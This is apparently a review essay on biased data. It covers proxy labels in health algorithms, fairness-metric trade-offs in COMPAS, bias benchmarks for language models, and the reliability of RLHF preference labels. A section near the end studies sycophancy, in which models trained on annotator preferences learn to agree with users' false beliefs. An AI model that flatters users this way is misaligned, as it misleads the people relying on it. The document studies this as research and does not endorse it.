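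Researchers have also tried to catch the problem earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tests a method that compares possible outcomes on a small sample of 1,024 patients to find the one that least distorts the comparison between groups. Such methods are probably widely needed, since the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021) reports that algorithms aimed at the wrong target are far more common than algorithms that fail because their data are unrepresentative. A trade article in HIT Consultant (2026) is weaker evidence, but it also says that many risk tools still explain who was expensive.

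Published accounts differ on whether an ordinary validity check would have caught the original error. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that the algorithm would have passed, because cost would have been accepted as a good measure of health care use. Jacobs and Wallach treat the case as a failure of discriminant and predictive validity, since patients with the same predicted costs differed in health by race. The two accounts are compatible, because cost is a good measure of use but a poor measure of need. Researchers therefore have to specify the construct before they can check validity, just as they do before they can measure bias.

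### Tal's target specification bias

Replacing cost with illness brings the data closer to what doctors care about. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, argues that data can still miss the target even when they record the right kind of outcome. In 1995, Rich Caruana trained a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients would die, to help hospitals decide whom to admit. It predicted deaths well, but a second program trained on the same records learned a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. Asthmatics with pneumonia did die less often, probably because doctors tended to send them straight to intensive care. A hospital that relied on the prediction might have sent asthmatic patients home.

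There was no reason to think anyone had miscounted the deaths. But the records showed who died under the care each patient received, while doctors needed to know who would die if everyone received the same care. Suppose asthmatics receive intensive care and 5% die, though 20% would die under ordinary care. Other patients receive ordinary care, and 10% die. The records would then show asthmatics at half the risk of other patients, even though they would be at twice the risk if everyone received ordinary care.

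Tal uses the term "target specification bias" for this gap between the outcome the data are meant to record and the outcome decision makers want to predict. It can remain after developers have corrected every wrong entry, replaced faulty diagnostic tests and balanced the sample. Choosing a better label won't fully remove it, because no label records what would have happened to a patient under a treatment the patient never had. Estimating that requires assumptions about causes and medical knowledge to support them.

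One could object that a model which predicts real deaths accurately is simply accurate, and that nobody designed it to answer hypothetical questions. Tal replies that accuracy should be judged against what the users want to know. That standard gives the objection some support, because a hospital forecasting next winter's deaths under its present practices should use the recorded deaths, and for that purpose the same data have no target specification bias. Tal also accepts that patients, doctors and insurers may specify the same target differently.

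### Why more data does not help

Larger samples reduce chance error. The expected squared error of an estimate has two parts:

E[(θ̂ − θ)²] = Var(θ̂) + Bias(θ̂)²

A larger sample reduces the variance but leaves the bias unchanged if the data are collected in the same way. With a random sample of 100 people from the lightly policed group, the estimated arrest rate will usually fall between 4% and 16%. With 10,000 people from a much larger group of the same kind, it will usually fall between 9.4% and 10.6%. The true rate of offending, 30%, is outside both ranges, so the larger sample only makes the researcher more confident of the wrong answer. Similarly, Tal notes that more records from the same hospital would not have revealed the danger to asthmatics, because its doctors would have kept giving them special treatment.

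*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that recording more about each person can improve predictions of the stand-in while worsening predictions of the target. In the arrest example, a model that ignores neighbourhood gives everyone a 15% risk. A model that uses it gives 20% in one neighbourhood and 10% in the other, and its Brier score for arrests improves from 0.1275 to 0.125. But everyone's true risk of offending is 30%, so the Brier score for offences worsens from 0.2325 to 0.235. The difference the model learned between neighbourhoods comes from patrols.

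Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that, in a broad class of models, adding an input makes a model trained on a stand-in worse at predicting the target whenever the input's correlation with the target is zero or has the opposite sign to its correlation with the stand-in, after accounting for the other inputs. If the stand-in differs from the target only by independent random noise, more information generally helps. They also trained two models to predict cost on a synthetic version of the data from Obermeyer and colleagues. One used 150 inputs, including past costs and demographics, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. The smaller model found more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, regardless of how many patients the care programme could take.

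Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the true outcome for a small group of people, if possible, and using it to check models trained on the stand-in. A few hundred careful health assessments could then be more useful than another million insurance claims. But someone has to decide that the target is health need before they know to carry out the assessments.

### Do height and death need a choice?

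Even height and death, which seem like plain facts, require choices about what to measure. Jacobs and Wallach point out that measuring height means deciding whether shoes and hair count, and whether to use a wheelchair user's standing or sitting height. A doctor calculating a dose and an architect checking a doorway could reasonably decide differently about shoes. In the pneumonia case, accurate death records could be used to answer one question about mortality but not another.

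Physics has the same problem. The official definition of the second refers to a caesium atom free from all outside disturbance, which no laboratory can provide. More than a dozen of the world's best atomic clocks approximate this definition, and they tick at slightly different rates. According to Tal, physicists treat none of these clocks as perfect. They estimate how far each one departs from the definition, for example by varying the density of the caesium atoms and calculating how fast the clock would tick at zero density.

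The objection is still partly right. Once people agree that height means the distance from the soles of the feet to the top of the head, a person's height does not depend on anyone's preferences. This definition is so widely shared that nobody needs to state it, and most departures from it change the result by only a few centimetres. Physicists likewise correct their clocks against a shared definition. In such cases, "unbiased" can sound complete without a stated construct because everyone assumes the same one. Health need has no such standard definition, and the choice between reasonable measures of it changed the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group by nearly a factor of two. Anyone who collects judgments of which answer is "better" has to ask whether annotators share a definition of that word.

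## Can fairness metrics show whether data are biased?

People who suspect that training data are biased often compare how a model trained on the data treats different groups. A fairness metric is a statistic for this comparison, such as the share of each group's creditworthy applicants that a lender's model rejects. Such a statistic can't reveal biased data on its own, because different metrics can support opposite conclusions about the same model. Someone still has to decide beforehand whom the data should represent and what the data should measure.

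The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to assess defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016, reporters at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants, and concluded that the tool was biased. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally accurate for both races. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) reanalysed ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and confirmed both findings.

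### Equal accuracy, unequal errors

Three rates describe how well a tool predicts reoffending, if a new arrest counts as reoffending. The false positive rate is the share of people with no new arrest whom the tool labels high-risk. The false negative rate is the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool does not label high-risk. The positive predictive value is the share of people labelled high-risk who have a new arrest. ProPublica compared false positive and false negative rates across races, while Northpointe compared positive predictive values.

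Suppose a tool covers two groups of 1,000 people each, and 500 people in the first group and 200 in the second are arrested again. Its makers want a predictive value of 80% and a false negative rate of 20% in both groups. In the first group, the tool must correctly label 400 of the 500. Those 400 must be 80% of everyone it labels, so it must label 500 people, 100 of them wrongly. The same steps for the second group give 160 correct labels and 40 wrong ones.

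| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest, labelled high-risk | 400 | 160 |
| New arrest, not labelled | 100 | 40 |
| No new arrest, labelled high-risk | 100 | 40 |
| No new arrest, not labelled | 400 | 760 |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 80% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The makers can't remove the gap in the last row by improving their software, because an equation ties the rates together. If p is the base rate, meaning the share of a group with a new arrest, then

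FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

where FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates and PPV is the predictive value. The last two factors multiply to 0.2 in both groups, but p/(1 − p) is 1 in the first group and a quarter in the second.

The makers could equalise the false positive rates, but they would have to give up something else. If they cut the first group's rate to 5% and kept its predictive value at 80%, the tool would give 25 wrong labels and 100 right ones, and so miss 400 of the 500 people with a new arrest. They could also accept false positive and false negative rates of 20% in both groups, but then half the labels in the second group would be wrong. In Broward County, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Chouldechova calculates that matching the white false positive rate at the same predictive value would mean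 missing about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended.

If a high-risk label adds a year to a person's sentence, then among people who are not arrested again, those in the first group serve 1.8 months more on average than those in the second.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for tools that give probabilities instead of labels. They ask for calibration within each group. They also ask that people who turn out positive have the same average score in both groups, and that people who turn out negative do too. Call these two averages x and y. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate, so

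p·x + (1 − p)·y = p

and therefore y = (1 − x) × p/(1 − p). With base rates of 50% and 20%, y must equal 1 − x and also a quarter of 1 − x. Both can hold only if x is 1 and y is 0, which is perfect prediction. The only other way to meet all three conditions is to have equal base rates. Coming close to all three requires coming close to one of these exceptions, and the result applies to human judges as much as to software.

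A gap in error rates is not enough to show that data are biased. Even if the 2,000 people in the example were entire populations with every arrest correctly recorded, the false positive rates would still be 20% and 5%.

### Must an unbiased predictor satisfy them all?

The theorems prove that no realistic predictor can meet every standard of fairness, but scholars disagree about whether this makes "unbiased" a contradiction in terms. Some think it does, and one concluded that there is no such thing as an unbiased program. The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* that none of eleven proposed criteria is a genuine requirement of fairness, except perhaps calibration within groups. If he is right, a predictor can be fair without meeting all the standards that the theorems show to be in conflict.

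In Hedden's argument, everyone in two rooms is about to flip a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads. In Room A, 120 people have coins with a 75% chance and 80 have coins with a 12.5% chance. In Room B, 100 people have coins with a 60% chance and 100 have coins with a 40% chance. On average, half the people in each room will flip heads, so the base rates are equal. An algorithm reads the labels, ignores the rooms, and predicts heads whenever the chance is above 50%.

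Nobody could make better predictions than the algorithm, and it is hard to see how it could be unfair to anyone because of their room. Yet its expected false positive rate is 30% in Room A and 40% in Room B, and its expected false negative rate is 10% in Room A and 40% in Room B. Of the eleven criteria, it satisfies only calibration. The labels are perfectly accurate and nobody is missing from the data. The error rates differ because the coins in Room B are harder to predict.

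Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarises a reply to Hedden that morally distinct types of prediction require different fairness constraints. One relevant difference is that a person's chance of arrest, unlike a coin's chance of heads, depends partly on how other people have treated them. Unequal error rates might therefore be unfair to defendants even though they are harmless to people flipping coins. But this reply concerns whether a gap in error rates is fair, and the coin example still shows that a large gap can arise from flawless data, even when base rates are equal.

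Hedden allows that violating a fairness criterion may be some evidence of unfairness, and the same seems true of bias in data. A large gap in error rates is a good reason to check who is missing from a dataset and how the outcomes were recorded, but the gap alone doesn't establish that the data are biased. Hu's argument about overlapping groups suggests that calibration, for its part, cannot determine what a score means for one person.

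### What the records leave out

Equal metrics can be misleading too. The false negative rate was 20% in both groups of 1,000. Suppose that the first group's records are complete but that 500 people in the second group also committed new offences, and police caught only 200 of them. The arrest records are the same as before, so every rate calculated from them is unchanged. If the 300 uncaught offenders are spread evenly among the 800 people with no new arrest, the tool labelled 15 of them high-risk and missed 285. Including the 40 it was already known to miss, the tool missed 325 of the 500 offenders, so its true false negative rate for the second group is 65%.

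Chouldechova acknowledges this problem and cites FBI figures in which police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes.

In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) argue that virtually every method for making algorithms fair relies on an unstated assumption about what the records leave out. They distinguish the construct that decision makers care about from the records those decision makers observe and the decisions they make. For example, a college might want students with grit but have only applicants' answers to a survey about perseverance.

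They contrast two assumptions. "What you see is what you get" means that the records closely reflect the construct, so applicants with similar survey answers have similar amounts of grit. "We're all equal" means that groups barely differ in the construct, so a large gap between their survey results must come from the survey itself. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) uses exact versions, in which the records match the construct perfectly or the groups are identical. In the example, the second group has 200 offenders under the exact version of "what you see is what you get" and, if the first group's records are complete, 500 under that of "we're all equal."

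Each assumption supports a different remedy. If the survey measures grit well, the college can be fair by treating applicants with similar answers similarly, and requiring equal admission rates when the groups really differ would be unfair to some of the better applicants. If the groups have equal grit but the survey understates it in one of them, equal admission rates prevent discrimination, while treating similar answers alike repeats the survey's error in the decisions. Friedler and colleagues prove versions of these claims, but yes-or-no decisions complicate them. Such decisions can never treat all similar applicants similarly, because two nearly identical people may fall on either side of a cut-off.

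Both assumptions could be false. The second group could contain 350 offenders, in which case the groups would differ, but by less than the records indicate. Friedler and colleagues recognise this possibility and say that people who suspect distorted records often assume equality because they cannot observe the construct.

"We're all equal" can also be a moral assumption. A college may believe that applicants from poor neighbourhoods are less prepared at eighteen, blame their schools, and decide that this difference should not count against them. The mathematics is the same as if the groups were equally prepared, but better evidence about applicants could refute only the factual version of the assumption.

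### Disagreement about fairness itself

Jacobs and Wallach regard fairness as a contested construct and argue that ProPublica and Northpointe were measuring different things under the same name. Equal predictive value reflects the idea that a score should mean the same thing for everyone, while equal error rates reflect the idea that groups should experience comparable mistakes. Choosing between these metrics means choosing between values, and Jacobs and Wallach worry that the mathematics hides this choice from defendants and others affected by it.

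They make the same point about individual fairness, the requirement to treat similar people similarly. This requirement is less neutral than it sounds, because somebody has to decide which people are similar. Two applicants with the same exam results may seem alike to one admissions officer and very different to another who knows that only one of them had a tutor.

Some disputes about metrics are ordinary disagreements about how to measure error rates. ProPublica counted COMPAS scores above 4 out of 10 as high-risk, and critics said the cut-off should be 7. Chouldechova could address that objection by showing that a significant gap remained at 7. Jacobs and Wallach's claim is most convincing when a dispute continues after everyone has agreed on the numbers, as the wider dispute over COMPAS did.

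People can disagree about fairness and still agree that some metrics are poor tests of it. Statistical parity requires a predictor to label the same share of each group positive. Even a perfect predictor violates it when base rates differ, and Hedden reports that it is widely rejected for this reason. A metric can also be too easy to satisfy. When base rates are equal, a tool that gives everyone the same score meets all three of Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions, even though its scores cannot distinguish one person from another.

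Parity may still be a sensible goal for a decision. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2024) describes the dating app Breeze, whose developers wanted to recommend dark-skinned and non-Dutch users as often as everyone else. Breeze asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether this would be preferential treatment. The Institute said it would not, and that Breeze was obliged to take measures. Even a perfect record of whom the app's users liked could not have determined how often it ought to recommend each group.

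### Benchmarks for language models

A court can at least compare a prediction with a later arrest, but no such outcome exists for checking what a language model associates with women or Muslims. Researchers instead use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items. Each item in CrowS-Pairs is a pair of sentences that differ only in the group they mention. In one pair, one sentence expresses surprise that a discovery came from a female astrophysicist, and the other that it came from a male one. If a model assigns a higher probability to the stereotypical sentence, this counts as bias. WinoBias tests whether a model more accurately identifies whom "he" or "she" refers to when the answer fits an occupational stereotype.

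van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues (2022), in *Undesirable Biases in NLP*, use the tools of psychological testing to ask whether such benchmarks measure bias. Measures of supposedly the same bias often fail to correlate positively with one another, which suggests that they capture different things. An early test called WEAT compares how closely a model associates certain words with lists of pleasant and unpleasant words. Replacing a list with another of similar meaning can reverse the result, and the scores don't seem to predict bias in applications built on the same word representations.

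The tests also have reliability problems. There is some evidence that scores change when researchers reword the instructions for the same test items. Gender-bias scores also varied when researchers retrained BERT, an older language model, from different random starting points. The test may be unreliable, or the retrained models may really differ in bias, and researchers can't tell which from the scores alone.

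A weak model can also appear unbiased because it lacks the language ability the test requires. Suppose a benchmark contains 1,000 sentence pairs, and an unbiased model should choose the stereotypical sentence half the time. A model that picks at random will score about 50%, the ideal result, while a more capable one that chooses the stereotype 60% of the time will appear more biased. Van der Wal and colleagues therefore recommend checking whether a bias score reflects general ability rather than bias.

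They also cite *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021), in which Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues list the pitfalls of fairness benchmarks, as an example of checking whether test items make sense given the theory behind them. A later survey, *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), similarly points out that StereoSet, another widely used benchmark, includes stereotypes that some people would consider neutral or positive, such as Asians being good at mathematics. StereoSet also covers some kinds of bias much more than others, so a model can seem fairer overall while remaining biased about religion or gender. If 90% of a benchmark's items concerned race and 10% religion, halving a model's bias on the race items would cut its average bias score by 45% without changing its bias about religion, assuming that it started out equally biased on both.

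Some critics want researchers to abandon the vague word "bias" and measure specific harms. Van der Wal and colleagues reply that psychologists have made progress in studying intelligence without an agreed definition, and that bias researchers can do the same if they state their assumptions. The comparison slightly overstates the case for bias benchmarks, because scores on different intelligence tests generally correlate, unlike scores on different bias benchmarks.

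Even a valid benchmark of a model's bias would not by itself show whether the training data are biased. Van der Wal and colleagues treat bias in a dataset and bias in a model as separate constructs, because a model's bias can have other sources. Compressing a model, for instance, may amplify an existing bias. To attribute the bias to the data, researchers would have to examine the data or change them and retrain the model.

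### With a stated target

Fairness metrics are more useful once someone has specified what the data are for. Suppose a court wants to predict new arrests within two years among all defendants in one county. Its arrest records then measure the right outcome, calibration shows whether the risk scores match actual arrest rates, and false positive rates show how mistakes fall on each group. The court still has to decide which mistakes matter most.

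If the court wants to predict new offences, it also needs a way to measure them that doesn't rely on arrests. Suppose researchers chose 100 people at random from the 800 in the second group whom the tool did not label high-risk, and could learn what they had done through confidential interviews. About 5 of the 100 will have offended if the arrest records are complete, and about 41 if police missed 300 offenders, as in the earlier example. Even this small sample would distinguish the two situations, although every metric based on arrests is identical in both.

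Benchmarks also need a target. A model that writes "she" in 80% of its sentences about nurses is ten percentage points too high if the target is a country where 70% of nurses are women, and thirty too high if the target is equal treatment of men and women. The equivalent of the confidential interviews for a preference dataset would have to be better evidence of what people value than the choices they have already made.

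## Do preference labels measure human values?

A preference label records that an annotator chose one answer over another. To treat it as evidence of the annotator's values, a developer has to assume that the annotator had a preference and that the task captured it. Because annotators disagree, the developer also has to assume that combining their labels recovers what they prefer as a group. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) identify these three assumptions in RLHF and argue that the first two often fail. No method of combining labels can give an unbiased estimate of preferences that people do not have, yet researchers have mostly argued about which method to use.

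### Answers without opinions

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave barely related answers when asked the same political question months apart. They seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. A labeling task can easily produce them by accident. For example, an annotator comparing two equally good greetings has to pick one if there is no "about the same" button.

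People can form a preference while answering a question, which psychologists call constructing the preference. In well-known experiments, people chose one option over another but rated the rejected option higher. People also reacted differently to a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate". A constructed preference gives some information about what a person cares about, but it also depends on which considerations the question brings to mind.

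A third problem is that people with firm preferences may understand the question differently. Psychologists say a question has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing for everyone who answers it. "Which answer is more helpful?" lacks this property if one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another actionable.

Each of these problems affects θ, the true quantity in the formula for bias. If an annotator has no preference, there is no θ to estimate for that person. If the preference changes with the wording, each wording has its own θ. If annotators interpret the question differently, their labels measure several different constructs, and no single θ describes them all.

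### Asking the same person again

The simplest test is to ask people the same question again. In the three-day retest from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people favoured the same answer 74% of the time if they had first rated it "much better" and 59% of the time if they had rated it "slightly better". A change to "about the same" counted as a mismatch, so some mismatches may be small changes of mind.

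Few preference datasets contain planned repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing ones for people who had rated nearly the same thing more than once. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk with 21 language models and rate the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of texts with similar meanings, and called a pair inconsistent if one person's two scores differed by at least 15 points. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (20%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

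The PluriHarms figure overstates the problem. Li and colleagues had a language model write eleven versions of each starting request, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, so two similar requests can differ in harm. The 673 cases come from only seven pairs of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that three pairs asked for the same thing in different words and that in the other four, one request was worse. In one of those four, the first request asks for a description of children tormenting a stray cat, and the second asks for days of abuse, with injuries. Rating the second 20 points higher is sensible, but it counts as one of the 240 inconsistencies. About 106 of the 240 are of this kind.

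A stricter count gives 78 of 673 cases, or 11.6%. In 47 of these, an annotator rated two equivalent requests more than 30 points apart, and in the other 31, an annotator rated the worse of two requests as less harmful by more than 15 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

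In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the 136 pairs to 44 in which the same person had rated the same answer from the same model to the same prompt. They then sorted the 44 pairs by likely cause.

| Likely cause | Cases | Example | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
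| Confusion or carelessness | 4 | An answer that merely repeated the user's question | 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63 and 85 |

The table cannot show how common non-attitudes are, because every case in it was chosen for a gap of at least 15 points. The sorting also relied on judgment. The researchers classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes, largely because they could not imagine a stable preference about small talk. Some of the repeated ratings may also have been made at the same time, because after the first turn of a PRISM conversation, participants rated two answers from the same model side by side, and a model can produce the same greeting twice.

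### What happens when the inconsistent annotators go

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistency changes the overall harm ratings. They grouped the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as privacy, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation expected in a random set of the same person's ratings. On average, the more consistent half of people rated requests 13.19 points more harmful than the less consistent half did.

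The paper's abstract presents this as a 13-point shift from filtering out inconsistent annotators, but 13.19 is the gap between the two halves. Dropping one of two equal halves would move the overall average by about half that, or 6.6 points.

According to the abstract, filtering also reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. To get this figure, the researchers repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and called a request harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. According to the paper's appendix, the verdict changed for 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%) when panels came only from the more consistent half of annotators, and for 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. The 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two, 28 out of 150. Verdicts in this dataset are unusually easy to reverse because Li and colleagues chose mostly borderline requests.

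The measure also probably doesn't identify people without real preferences, because it compares ratings of different requests. Suppose five privacy requests range from asking how a school stores grades to asking for a named child's records. An annotator who rates all five 90 looks very consistent, while one who rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 looks inconsistent but may have read them more carefully. Part of the link with harshness could also come from the scale, since ratings near 100 have little room to vary.

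The best-supported result is that about one in six judgments of equivalent requests differed by more than 30 points, though it rests on only three pairs of requests. Nobody has yet shown how this inconsistency affects a trained model, and Ghafouri and colleagues call it an open question whether filtering or reweighting annotators would produce a better reward model.

A different experiment suggests that the usual checks on reward models might miss the problem. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose between AI answers and then explain their choices. In 200 trials, the explanation page secretly showed the answer they had rejected, and participants did not object 91% of the time. One praised the substituted answer as "specific and accurate", although it described Lucifer as a planet. This is weaker evidence against the labels than it sounds, because people made their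 choices before the swap, and forgetting a choice does not make it meaningless. Some explanations also fitted the original answer better.

Wu also trained reward models on data with some of the labels reversed. Reward models are usually tested on how often they pick the answer that people preferred. Reversing 10% of labels at random lowered this accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing 30% did far more damage when the reversed labels were the closest calls, which are also the judgments that people in the memory study were least likely to repeat.

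### Consistent answers to different questions

Asking annotators the same question twice cannot reveal that they understand it differently. Suppose ten annotators are asked whether a detailed answer or a comforting one is more helpful. Seven take "helpful" to mean informative and choose the detailed answer, and three take it to mean supportive and choose the comforting one. A week later each makes the same choice again, so the labels look perfectly reliable. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these labels scores the detailed answer higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. But all ten may agree about which answer is more informative and which is more supportive. The 0.85 depends on how many annotators read "helpful" each way, and measures neither how informative nor how supportive the answers are.

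Ghafouri and colleagues recommend other tools for this problem. Researchers can interview annotators about how they understood the instructions. They can also use differential item functioning, which identifies questions that groups answer differently even when they respond alike to related questions. If the results show that annotators value different things, a developer might train models that adapt to each user, but if annotators only understood a word differently, the developer should rewrite the question.

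Some developers have deliberately left key terms undefined for annotators. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) quotes an Anthropic paper whose goal was "not to define or prescribe what 'helpful' and 'harmless' mean", and whose crowdworkers mostly interpreted the words for themselves. Researchers in another study asked annotators how far a text was "aligned with the human value: morality". Kirk and colleagues compare "alignment" to what political theorists call an empty signifier, a term everyone can support because nobody has fixed its meaning. A company can promise alignment with human values without defining the term, but its annotators have to give it some meaning before they can choose an answer.

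*The Empty Signifier Problem* distinguishes two legitimate approaches, prescriptive and descriptive. In a prescriptive project, researchers write detailed guidelines for every annotator to apply in the same way, and they treat disagreement as error. In a descriptive project, they leave the interpretation to annotators in order to learn how they differ. "Unbiased" can have a meaning under either approach, since the target is the guideline in the first and the spread of people's own readings in the second. Mixing the two causes problems. The paper cites a project in which researchers called the quality of a summary "subjective and multidimensional" and, on the same page, discussed averaging away disagreement as noise. If seven annotators prefer one summary and three prefer another, the three minority labels are probably errors in a prescriptive project, but in a descriptive one all ten labels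 are evidence of how people differ.

PRISM took the descriptive approach, giving participants no guidelines on what makes an answer good. It also allows a rough check of whether choices reflect stated values. Participants first rated how important it was for an AI to be factual, creative, safe and so on, and later rated how much such qualities had mattered when they chose a model's answer. The two sets of ratings were only weakly correlated. The researchers suggest that the particular conversations, models or task design may explain this. But someone inferring a participant's values would get noticeably different results from the survey than from the conversations.

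### When annotators reward agreement

Labels can also be stable and still reward something other than the quality a developer wants. The most studied example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how a slight preference for agreement among annotators can become a stronger one in the model. In an idealised version of RLHF, training gives each answer the probability

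π(answer) ∝ π₀(answer) × e^(β × r(answer))

where π₀ is its probability before training, r is its score from the reward model, and β is how strongly training pursues a high score.

Suppose that when users state a false belief, a model agrees with them 20% of the time before training. Annotators prefer an answer that agrees over one that corrects the user in 60% of comparisons, so a Bradley–Terry model scores agreement higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If all agreeing answers share one score and all corrections share another, training at β = 1 multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5, and the model agrees 27% of the time. At β = 3, it agrees 46% of the time.

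This effect depends on the average of the log-odds, so a majority for agreement does not always produce it. If agreement wins 60% of the time in nine kinds of comparison but only 1% of the time in a tenth, the average is slightly negative and weak training will favour correction.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above correction. They took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. The agreeing replies had a higher average score on 30–40% of the questions, and the correcting replies scored higher on the rest.

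The preference datasets show a similarly mixed pattern. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how much the answers in three datasets validated what users had said. The share of comparisons in which people preferred the more validating answer exceeded the share in which they preferred the less validating one by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers choose the more helpful answer. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where website visitors vote on answers to their own prompts, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which samples people in five countries to study diverse values.

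Much of this agreement was appropriate because the user was right, but the cases where the user was wrong are more worrying. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when people label answers to their own prompts, because they tend to share the mistakes in those prompts. The high figure for Chatbot Arena fits this conjecture, though the three datasets also differ in users, topics and instructions.

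*ELEPHANT* (2025) looked at 1,404 requests for personal advice in preference datasets. The preferred answers offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. Whether this counts as bias depends on what the labels are for. They may accurately record which advice people like to receive, but they could still be a biased measure of which advice would serve people well, in the same way that arrest records are a biased measure of crime.

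Preference data may also get too much blame for sycophantic models. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three openly documented models for sycophancy after each stage of training, using three benchmarks. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. This is compatible with Shapira and colleagues' theorem, because training can increase agreement on some questions and reduce it on others. The results also mean that a developer could remove all flattery from the preference labels and still have a sycophantic model.

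### Can better statistics repair the labels?

Some models of noisy labels add terms to Bradley–Terry for each annotator's reliability or each item's difficulty. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that these can help. If someone prefers an answer in 75% of contexts, it is reasonable to train on this as a weak preference. But an even split between two answers could come from people with no opinion, people whose opinion changes with the wording, or two groups that interpret "helpful" differently. A developer might want to discard the labels in one of these cases and rewrite the question in another. If the cases produce identical labels, no noise model can distinguish them without further information, such as repeated questions or interviews.

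Errors sometimes average out in large datasets. One of the equivalent pairs in PluriHarms consists of two requests for how to find security flaws in an app. Although 22% of annotators rated the two versions more than 30 points apart, the average ratings were almost equal, at 48.2 and 49.3. For the two reactor requests, however, the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. Adding more annotators would make both averages more precise, but it wouldn't show which wording gives the right one.

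Carelessness is a simpler explanation than missing or constructed preferences, and it probably accounts for some cases, such as high ratings for answers that only repeated the question. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks. The results for individual pairs support them. Only 5% of annotators gave very different ratings to two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs, compared with 24% for the reactor requests. Largely the same people rated both pairs, so random clicking should have produced closer rates.

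Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) argue in *Position* that disagreement between annotators should be preserved for its own sake, because it reflects the variety of human values. They describe how their field first treated disagreement as noise, and later as a signal that could improve models. They cite an analysis of two preference datasets in which annotators disagreed on more than 30% of examples, and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of the disagreements. They recommend publishing each annotator's labels instead of a single label for each example.

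Li and colleagues' results also suggest that disagreement is partly systematic. Annotators who had experienced more abuse online tended to rate requests as more harmful, and more educated annotators tended to rate them as less harmful. But annotators' traits by themselves explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, compared with 27% for features of the requests.

Publishing every label prevents the majority from hiding minority answers, but it also preserves non-attitudes, the answers people give when they have no real opinion. Suppose 50 of 100 annotators call a request harmful. The 100 may be split into two firm camps, or they may all be guessing, and the published labels would look much the same. If researchers asked again, nearly everyone in the firm camps would repeat their answer, compared with about half of the guessers. Even if all 100 repeated their answers, researchers would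 still have to ask what they had taken "harmful" to mean.

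## Whose judgments should a preference dataset represent?

Suppose every annotator has a firm preference and understands the question the same way. A developer asks people in two countries whether they approve of an answer. In country A 80% approve, and in country B 20% do. Country A has nine times as many people, but 70% of the developer's chatbot users are in country B. The overall approval rate depends on how much weight each country gets.

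| Weighting | Country A | Country B | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| By population | 90% | 10% | 74% |
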